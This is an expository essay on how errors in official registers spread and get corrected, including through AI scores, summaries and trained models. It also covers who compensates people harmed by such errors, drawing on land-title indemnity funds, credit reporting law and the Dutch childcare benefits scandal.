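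Freilich and Soomi Kim also studied scientific data that the same researchers had published in both a journal article and a patent. After journals retracted the articles, citations to them fell steeply, but citations to the matching patents did not. Journals put a prominent notice on a retracted article, but patents have no equivalent. People who cite patents may also have different habits from people who cite articles, so the notice may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a correction needs to appear where people read the original claim.

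Freilich and Price call for better incentives and clearer responsibility for corrections, and they expect technology to make corrections easier. A keeper of official records could have a duty to correct every mistake it learns of, including those nobody has complained about. Freilich's earlier proposal for official retractions would also help if both people and software could read the notices. A program that copies only the name and date from a scanned page would miss a warning at the top.

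### Rules for passing corrections on

The Netherlands tries to reduce conflicting copies by making public bodies use ten central base registers, which cover such things as people, property and vehicles. Officials who doubt a registered address must report it to the municipality, which may investigate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Address fraud*. Under a similar duty, the council that found a "dead" tenant living in her flat would have had to report the discrepancy to the identity register instead of just flagging her for fraud.

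Central registers can also spread mistakes faster. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Fragmented approach to combating fraud with basic registers* (2014) warned that shared errors could stop benefits and lead to wrongful fines, and called for one central desk to resolve them. The court's *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019) reported that people still found it very difficult to discover where and when an error had occurred. Both findings show that officials' duty to report doubts did not make errors easy for citizens to resolve, though neither measures how often officials make such reports.

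The habit of trusting the register may weaken the duty, because officials who never look beyond the register have little reason to doubt it. Leiden Security and Global Affairs cites 2018 research that found Dutch authorities treated key register data as decisive and ignored relevant information outside the databases.

An accurate central entry doesn't help if an office uses an old copy. The ombudsman described a Mr Jansen, who moved to Belgium and told his municipality. The vehicle agency had this information through a link to the population register, but still gave his old address to the office that collects fines. He appealed against a fine and gave his new address, but the prosecutor kept writing to the old one. He therefore missed his chance to go to court, and in 2006 the police locked him up over €215.63. The case predates the current Dutch law, but the same could happen wherever offices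 keep their own copies.

When an office corrects personal data under Article 16 of the EU's GDPR, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the office must also tell her who the recipients are.

The *Proximus* case (2022) shows both the value of this approach and its weakness. A man asked Proximus, a Belgian telephone company, to remove his details from its directories, and it did. His own telephone company then sent a routine update, and Proximus's system published them again. The EU's Court of Justice held that Proximus had to take steps to inform the company that supplied the data, as well as those that had received it. But the man had noticed himself that his details were back, and a person who doesn't notice may never benefit from the rule.

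Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry and must remove anything it can't verify. A lender that finds it supplied wrong information must send the correction to every national bureau that received the information. A bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the lender certifies that the entry is accurate, and it must tell the person within five business days of restoring it.

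The evidence on these rules is mixed. A 2015 follow-up study by the Federal Trade Commission found that deleted entries rarely reappeared. But 84 of the 121 people with unresolved disputes still believed their reports contained errors. They may have been mistaken, but a bureau can also "verify" an entry by asking the lender to check the same wrong record. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax, one of the three big bureaus, to pay $15 million for failures that included ignoring people's evidence and letting deleted errors return.

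In any of these systems, a correction may be sent but not applied. If a register notifies 12 offices and each independently has a 95% chance of applying the correction properly, the chance that all 12 do so is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The register should ask each office to confirm the change, chase those that don't reply, and tell the person which offices have not yet confirmed.

### Scores, summaries and trained models

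AI makes corrections harder because it produces new data from old entries. If Kowsoleea's false record existed today, a machine-learning model might use it to calculate a risk score, and a language model might write "known drug offender" in another agency's case summary. A third system might then learn from the score and the summary. Correcting the police database alone would not change the score, the summary or the third system.

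A score is the easiest to put right. If the office has kept the model and the other inputs, it can replace the false entry and recompute the score in seconds. It should also check other people's scores, since a model that uses family or business links might have marked down Kowsoleea's wife or his company. But a new score doesn't reverse a loan refusal or a house search based on the old one, so the office has to find those decisions and reopen them.

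A false claim is harder to find in a summary because it is part of ordinary prose. A search for "43 offences" would miss a summary that says "long criminal history". If the office stored links from each summary to its sources, it can find the affected summaries and write new ones from the corrected record. Otherwise it may have to reread every file about the person. An official may also have pasted the old summary into a letter or a court document, and writing a new summary will not correct that copy.

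A model trained on a wrong entry may memorise a false claim about a particular person, or learn a false pattern and apply it to others. One mistaken entry among millions will usually have little influence on general patterns, but a repeated mistake can have a lot. Suppose HMRC had trained a model on its 23,794 suspended claims and labelled every family as having left the UK. About 59% of the labels would have been wrong, and the model might have learned to flag anyone in Northern Ireland who flew abroad.

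Retraining a model from scratch on corrected data removes the old entries' direct influence on it. This can take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less, known as machine unlearning. One method, SISA, splits the training data into separate parts and trains a small model on each. When an entry changes, only the model trained on the part containing it needs retraining, starting from a version saved before it used the entry.

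This works well for a single error. If there are S equal parts and k errors fall into them at random, the expected number of parts to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

With 100 parts, one error affects one part, but 100 errors affect about 63 parts, and 500 affect more than 99. A keeper could reduce the work by putting all entries from one council or software version in the same part, since their errors are likely to share a cause. But the model might then learn less well, because each part would contain less varied data.

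Other unlearning methods adjust an existing model without retraining it. They usually take less computing, but it is hard to prove that they have removed the influence of the old data. Even complete retraining does not change decisions already made. Other offices may still be running copies of the old model, or may have trained new models on its output.

Blocking stops a system from displaying a false claim but leaves the claim in the model. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Blocking is a useful emergency measure when a system is accusing someone of a crime. But a filter on a name can also hide true information or affect other people with the same name, and it may miss a description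 that does not use the name.

For official records, the safer design is to keep facts about individuals out of the model's training data and have the software look them up in the register each time it needs them. A correction then takes effect at the next lookup, without retraining. The software must consult the current register, not a saved copy, and log each lookup so that the register's keeper can find the decisions that relied on a wrong entry.

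## Compensation, and what money cannot replace

Correcting every copy of an entry doesn't compensate someone for what they lost while it was wrong. Sometimes the wrong entry stays because the law protects a person who relied on it. If a forger sells Ann's house and the law lets the buyer keep it, Ann can only seek compensation.

### The Torrens bargain

Torrens systems protect buyers at some owners' expense, so they also promise to pay the owners who lose. The money comes from an assurance fund, to which every owner contributes a little.

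The early Australian funds commonly charged a halfpenny in the pound, about 0.2% of the land's value, when land first came under the system. The owner of a £500 farm paid just over £1. In *Gill v. Johnson*, a 1937 Californian appeal, the court called such a fund "a form of insurance" and the fees premiums. But unlike an ordinary insurer, which charges a new premium each year and can raise it, many Torrens funds charged once and covered the land for as long as it stayed on the register, however much its price rose.

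Funds also differ in when they pay. Under a fund of last resort, Ann must first sue the forger, win, and show that she can't collect the money. A fund of first resort pays her directly and then tries to recover the money from the forger. McCormack (1992), in *Torrens and Recording*, notes that some American statutes made claimants first exhaust their remedies against other people, and some also required a lawsuit against the registrar.

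Making the victim sue first keeps the levy low and makes the wrongdoer pay where possible. But forgers tend to disappear or spend the money, so Ann may pay a lawyer to win a judgment she can't collect. A public body is better placed to pursue a forger because it has its own lawyers and can wait years for the money.

### England's indemnity rules

England and Wales have a fund of first resort. *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002) lets a person claim an indemnity for loss caused by rectification of the register, or by a mistake that could only be corrected by rectification. It also covers mistakes in official searches and copies, and documents the registry loses. Claimants don't have to show that anyone was at fault, which helps people harmed by software because they would otherwise have to prove that its designers were careless.

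A person who acted honestly under a forged deed can claim compensation too. If Ann gets her house back, the law treats Ben as having lost it through the rectification, "as if the disposition had not been forged". In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the registrar had cancelled a forged mortgage held by a lender and refused to compensate the lender. He argued that the cancellation was not a rectification because a forged mortgage had never been valid against the true owner. Solicitors Journal's *Faith and understanding* reports that the High Court awarded the lender a full indemnity. The Court of Appeal upheld the award.

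A claimant's carelessness reduces their compensation. If Ben's failure to check the seller's identity caused a quarter of a £100,000 loss, he might receive £75,000. He receives nothing if it caused the whole loss, or if any fraud of his own contributed to it. A previous owner's carelessness counts against someone who inherited the land from them, but not against someone who bought it and registered the purchase.

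Illinois was more generous to careless claimants. McCormack describes a 1962 case in which a savings and loan association accepted a forged mortgage that its own officer had improperly notarized. The court still made the fund pay because the registrar had missed obvious forgeries. It feared that people would stop trusting the system if a claimant's slight mistake could bar compensation for a registrar's gross one. England's method of dividing the loss addresses that concern and still gives lenders a reason to check.

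The valuation rules can leave compensation far below the loss. Suppose Ann's house was mistakenly registered in Ben's name in 2010, when it was worth £200,000, and is worth £400,000 in 2026.

- If the register is corrected in Ann's favour, Ben's indemnity for the house can be up to £400,000, its value just before the correction.
- If Ben keeps the house, Ann's indemnity for it can't exceed £200,000, its value when the mistake was made.

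Ann would also receive simple interest at one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate. If her interest rate averaged 2.5% over the 16 years, it would add £80,000. She would still be £120,000 short of the price of a similar house. The person who loses the home can therefore receive much less than the person who has to give it back.

If a claim is disputed, the claimant has six years from when she knew of it, or should have known, to ask a court to decide it. She can recover reasonable legal costs, but normally only if the registrar agreed to them. HM Land Registry says it won't usually make her sue anyone else first. After paying her, it can recover the money from a fraudster or use any legal claims she had against other people.

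The registry has given up its right to sue a conveyancer for an inadequate identity check if the conveyancer carried out the registry's higher standard of digital check. This encourages lawyers to use better checks. It also means that if an AI-generated face gets past one, the public is more likely to bear the loss.

These rules cover the register of title. The owner of 11 Mill Lane probably can't use them, because software put her neighbour's debt in a different register, the Local Land Charges Register. The Local Land Charges Act 1975 compensates buyers when a charge exists but the register or an official search fails to show it, so somebody who bought number 17 after a clear search could claim. The Act gives the owner of number 11 no similar right for a charge that should never have appeared. She might get a discretionary payment for poor administration or have a claim under data protection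 law, but neither is as dependable as an indemnity. A keeper that uses AI to fill a register should compensate people for false entries as well as missing ones.

### What HM Land Registry pays

In the year to March 2026, HM Land Registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims. Its financial review uses a different accounting measure, under which £1.6 million was allocated against 948 claims.

| Type of claim | Claims paid | Amount, including costs | Share of total |
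|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | £932,886 | 38% |
| Errors or omissions in register entries | 80 | £909,628 | 37% |
| Extent of registered land | 77 | £361,395 | 15% |
| Errors in filed extracts | 341 | £83,411 | 3% |
| Lost documents and administrative errors | 252 | £120,234 | 5% |
| Other | 20 | About £34,000 | 1% |

Most claims are small. The 593 claims for filed extracts, lost documents and administrative errors averaged about £340 each, while the five fraud claims averaged about £187,000. The largest payment was £580,183, for a property transferred with a forged deed. The annual cost therefore depends heavily on a few serious cases. The registry received nine new fraud claims during the year with a combined stated value of about £6 million, more than twice everything it paid out, although claims often settle for less.

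In an ordinary year, guaranteeing the register costs very little compared with running it. The payments come to about nine pence for each of the 27 million titles, or about 0.5% of the registry's income of £500.6 million.

Low payments don't prove that the register has few mistakes, because some people never discover an error and others can't show a financial loss. A further 278 claims settled without payment, including two fraud claims valued at £985,000. According to the registry's accounts, nobody knows how many unreported errors the register contains.

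Recoveries were also small. The registry got back £112,192, or 4.6% of what it paid that year, down from £399,185 the year before. These sums vary a lot and may relate to older payments. Still, they suggest that if victims had to sue first, many would spend time and money pursuing people who couldn't pay.

### Why American Torrens funds failed

California voters approved an assurance fund in 1914 with 61.5% of the vote (UC Law SF, 1914), but a single claim later emptied it.

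In 1917 a landowner named Austin asked a court to register his land and cancel a $55,000 trust deed, a kind of mortgage, that a Nevada company held over it. The court did so, relying on a false statement that the company had been served notice. Austin immediately transferred the land to Thomason, who sold it to Thomas Gill and his wife in February 1918. Days later, a federal lawsuit began over the trust deed. The Gills eventually lost, and the land was sold in 1927 to pay the old debt.

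The Gills had bought their land for $31,400. In *Gill v. Johnson* the court awarded them $48,000, the land's value when they lost it. This was fair to the Gills, who needed enough to replace what they had lost, but the fund had collected its fee years earlier, on a lower value.

The State Lands Commission's *Report on Land Title Law of California* (1953) explains why the fund couldn't cover the judgment. Each owner had paid 0.1% of the land's assessed value once, at first registration. At that rate, paying this one judgment, before interest, took the fees from land assessed at $48 million. The award left the fund in deficit, and about 79,000 parcels had no financial protection from the system. Between 1937 and 1949, owners statewide obtained only four new original certificates. California repealed the law in 1955.

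Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, got its Torrens law after the fire of 1871 destroyed the county's land records, and by 1937 the system covered about 20% of the county's 1.3 million parcels, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Torrens Title*. The county backed its compensation fund with its own assets and credit, so one large claim could not have emptied it.

The Torrens system failed because it was slow and expensive to run. McCormack cites a 1978 study that found each Torrens transfer cost the county $122.52, compared with $19.19 under deed recording. By 1989, a buyer could wait more than two years for a new certificate. Lenders also wanted to sell their mortgages to national investors, who would not accept a Torrens certificate as proof of title. About 95% of Torrens transfers therefore also involved title insurance, so many owners paid for two guarantees. The legislature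 voted to abolish the system in 1991, and the county began phasing it out the next year.

Hennepin County, Minnesota, shows that these failures weren't inevitable. A Torrens transfer there cost $32.12, compared with $20.12 for a recorded one, and the county later ran the system without a subsidy. Even so, nine of the 20 American states that had passed Torrens laws appeared to have repealed them by 2005, according to Virtual Underwriter's *Underwriting Manual*. Such systems need both a solvent fund and enough competent staff to register a sale promptly.

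### Private title insurance

Most American buyers rely on title insurance instead. ALTA (2026), the insurers' trade association, reports that the industry collected $18.5 billion in premiums in 2025 and paid just over $667 million in claims, about 3.6% of premiums. American property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, homes and businesses, had a loss ratio of 66.5% that year, according to NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). That ratio includes the cost of handling claims, so the comparison is only rough.

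The low payout could mean that title insurers search the records well or that they charge too much. A car insurer can't prevent most accidents, but a title insurer searches the records first and asks the seller to fix any defect it finds. Much of the premium pays for that work and for the agents who do it. McCormack also takes the low losses as evidence that American deed recording is safer than its critics suggest. But buyers rarely shop around, so insurers may be able to overcharge.

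| | HM Land Registry's indemnity | American title insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Included in registration fees | A separate premium, usually for each purchase or new mortgage |
| Paid out in the latest year | £2.4 million, 0.5% of the registry's income | $667 million, 3.6% of premiums |
| Who can claim | Anyone who suffers a loss the Schedule covers | The policyholder |
| Limit for lost land | Its value on a date set by the Schedule | The sum in the policy |
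| Legal costs | Reasonable costs, normally with the registrar's consent | The insurer defends the title or pays for the defence |

The percentages measure different things, because registration fees pay for running the whole register. Title insurance can also cover some risks that a Torrens fund leaves out, such as having no legal access to the land. But a standard policy generally covers only defects that existed when the buyer bought. Craig Adams, whose house in Raleigh was the subject of a false deed, might have needed a broader policy to cover a forgery filed after his purchase.

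### One fault, thousands of claims

A keeper's expected payments in a year can be written as:

E = N × p × L

Total compensation is the number of entries multiplied by the share that lead to a paid claim and by the average payment. HM Land Registry had about 27 million entries in 2025-26. About 0.003% of them led to a paid claim, and the average payment was £3,151, which gives a total of £2.4 million.

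If the claims are independent, their total number is easy to predict. With 775 expected claims, chance alone would usually move the number by about 28 in either direction. The total cost varies more, because one forged transfer can cost as much as hundreds of lost documents.

A software fault makes this assumption false. Suppose a machine-learning model reads lenders' old letters and wrongly removes 2,700 mortgages, equal to 0.01% of titles, from the register. The owners sell their houses without repaying the loans, the buyers take the houses free of the mortgages, and the lenders can't recover the money from the sellers. All the figures in this table are invented except the first average loss, which is the registry's own figure.

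| Average loss per title | Cost of the fault | Compared with 2025-26 payments |
|---|---|---|
| £3,151 | £8.5 million | 3.5 times |
| £20,000 | £54 million | 22 times |
| £100,000 | £270 million | 111 times |
| £300,000 | £810 million | 332 times |

The model would have been right about 99.99% of titles, yet at £100,000 each the fault would cost as much as 111 ordinary years.

The cost depends heavily on how soon somebody finds the mistake. If 5% of the houses are sold each year and staff find the mistake after one year, 135 houses will have been sold, and the loss will be £13.5 million instead of £270 million. Staff can restore the other mortgages before anyone relies on the faulty entries. Regular checks of a random sample of entries may therefore save more than a larger fund would pay out.

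### Who could cover it

HM Land Registry had set aside £43.3 million for indemnity claims at the end of March 2026, including £33.7 million for errors already in the register that nobody had yet reported. Government actuaries base the estimate on past claims, and the registry tests it against worse assumptions. The worst combination tested, which includes 10% more unreported claims than expected and payments on them 10% larger, comes to £62.9 million. The registry says this is not the maximum it could owe, and a fault that multiplied claims many times over would be outside the tested range.

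Saving enough in advance would be difficult. If a £270 million fault had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected cost would be £2.7 million a year, or ten pence per title. That charge would be easy to collect, but it would take a century to raise £270 million, and the fault could happen in the first year.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, could fill part of the gap. In a hypothetical contract, the keeper pays the first £50 million of a loss and the reinsurer pays the next £200 million. The keeper would still pay £70 million of a £270 million loss. A reinsurer might also charge a lot or exclude software faults, because it has little past data to price them. If several countries used the same model, the reinsurer could face claims from all of them at once.

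A government can spread the loss more cheaply. In this example, £270 million is about £10 per title, and the Treasury can borrow the money and recover it over several years. The Treasury already funds HM Land Registry's indemnity provision. But a keeper with unlimited backing has less incentive to prevent mistakes. Charging part of each loss to the keeper's own budget would preserve some of that incentive, as long as the charge did not delay anyone's compensation.

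The supplier of a faulty system should also pay, but its contribution may be small. Technology contracts usually cap liability, and a £10 million cap would cover less than 4% of this loss. A small supplier could also go bankrupt. The registry can use a claimant's legal rights against other people, but a homeowner has no contract with the company that built the model and may have no claim against it that the registry could use. The registry therefore needs to write its own right of recovery into its contract with the supplier. Where its staff built the system, as they did with the tool that reads local land charges, there may be no outside company to recover money from.

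The best arrangement is probably a modest reserve for ordinary claims, state backing for rare large ones, and enough liability for the supplier that it tests its product carefully. Reinsurance is worth buying only if it costs less than the state's own borrowing and covers software faults. Claimants should not have to wait while these organisations argue about how much each should pay.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

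The Netherlands shows how hard it is to compensate a large group of people for harm. From 2013 its tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by risk, and officials checked the claims with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model only chose whom to check, and many families came under suspicion in other ways. Officials then read the law so harshly that a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros.

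Some parents lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after promising each wronged family at least €30,000. Parents who had lost more could ask for an individual assessment.

In 2020 the government set aside about €500 million. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, officials had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, and estimates of the total cost had passed €9 billion. Many families were still waiting for a full assessment. The government hoped to finish in 2027, more than a decade after some families received their first wrongful demand.

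The flat payments of €30,000 each to 40,000 families come to €1.2 billion, only a small part of the bill. The rest includes individual damages, cancelled debts, payments to children and the cost of running the scheme. Detailed assessments also take time. To use invented figures, spending 40 hours on each of 40,000 families would take 1.6 million hours, or about five years for 200 full-time assessors.

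A flat sum is quicker than a detailed assessment, but it gives some people too much and others too little. It also attracts applications from people who don't qualify, which staff have to check. Even so, a keeper that has harmed thousands of people should use its own records to find them, pay each a flat sum first, and leave detailed assessments for those who want more. Australia's latest Robodebt settlement offers a similar choice. The first payment should not require anyone to give up a larger claim, because families in debt may accept too little when they need money immediately.

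Where a wrongful debt helped to break up a family, a payment years later could not give back the time they had lost. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed outside their homes. When it compared affected families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made such placements more likely, so nobody can attribute all of them to the tax authority.

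### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives a way to think about which losses money can replace. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take a right must get the holder's consent and pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the right without consent but must pay a price set by a court or another public body. The holder of an inalienable right can't sell it, even if she wants to.

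Suppose Ann's house has a market value of £400,000, but she wouldn't sell it for less than £500,000. Under a property rule, she keeps it unless somebody offers her £500,000. Under a liability rule, someone can take it by paying her £400,000, which leaves her £100,000 worse off by her own valuation.

Under immediate indefeasibility, Ann has only the protection of a liability rule against an honest buyer who bought from the forger. The buyer keeps the land, and the assurance fund compensates Ann in the buyer's place. Under the deferred rule, she keeps the protection of a property rule and can recover the land until a second honest buyer registers. The choice between the two depends partly on how well money can replace what she loses.

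Money usually compensates Ann well for losing a house she rents out, because she bought it for its income and can buy another. The payment must reflect current prices and arrive soon, and it should cover lost rent and the cost of buying again. A payment capped at the house's value on the date of an old mistake does not meet these requirements.

A family home is harder to replace with money. Its owner may care about a school, a neighbour or a room adapted for a disabled child, and market value leaves out much of this. English law partly allows for such losses. When a public body compulsorily buys somebody's home, the owner usually receives an extra 10% of its value, up to a limit. A similar supplement would improve an indemnity, but some owners would still rather have the house.

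The law forbids voters to sell their votes. If an election office could remove an eligible voter from the roll and pay her £100, the effect would be the same as a forced sale. Restoring her to the roll after the election protects only her future votes, as many people in West Bengal found, so any remedy has to come before the election.

Money can't replace a legal identity. If a register marks Maria Jones as dead, a payment could make up for her missed pension and travel costs, but it would not let her renew a passport or marry. Compensation should come on top of correcting the record, and the register's keeper should never be able to offer it instead.

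Back payment in six months doesn't feed someone who has nothing today or cover the debts she runs up while she waits, even though a lost benefit seems the easiest loss to repay because it is already money. Continuing her benefit during the dispute works like a property rule, because the office can't take the money until it has proved its case.

### When a conclusive entry is fair

Making an entry conclusive is easiest to defend where someone has relied on it, money can put the person who loses out in roughly the position she would have been in, and a solvent body will pay promptly. A wrongly transferred investment flat can meet all three conditions. Entries that decide votes, identities and basic benefits normally fail the first two. Nobody relies on a particular woman's absence from the voter roll, so making her removal conclusive protects no one and deprives her of a vote that money can't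 replace.

People sometimes rely on an identity register that is wrong. If it wrongly lists Maria Jones as dead, a bank may pay her savings to her heirs in good faith. The law can protect the bank for that payment and compensate her for the money without treating her as dead for any other purpose.

Land registrars and lenders could object that a rule based on the owner's attachment would make titles uncertain. A buyer can't see from the register whether a house is an investment or somebody's childhood home. Owners would have reason to exaggerate their attachment, and judges would have to decide whether they were sincere. Lenders would face more disputes and might charge every borrower more. If the average loss is small, most owners could be better off with a firm rule and a generous payment.

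The law can partly meet this objection by relying, as England's possession rule does, on facts a buyer can check, such as who lives in the house. A lender can send someone to visit the property, although that costs money and slows automated registration. A fixed supplement for people who lose their homes would also be more predictable than asking a judge to put a monetary value on their feelings.

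A harder objection is that both sides may have a home to lose. If Ben bought Ann's house honestly and has raised his children there for ten years, returning it to her would take away his family's home, as the forger took away hers. Whichever of them the rule favours, the other gets only money. The court then has to decide which of them money would compensate better, as New Zealand's judges already can. If Ann was away for a year caring for a parent and Ben bought the house last month, she should usually get it back, and the fund should pay Ben.
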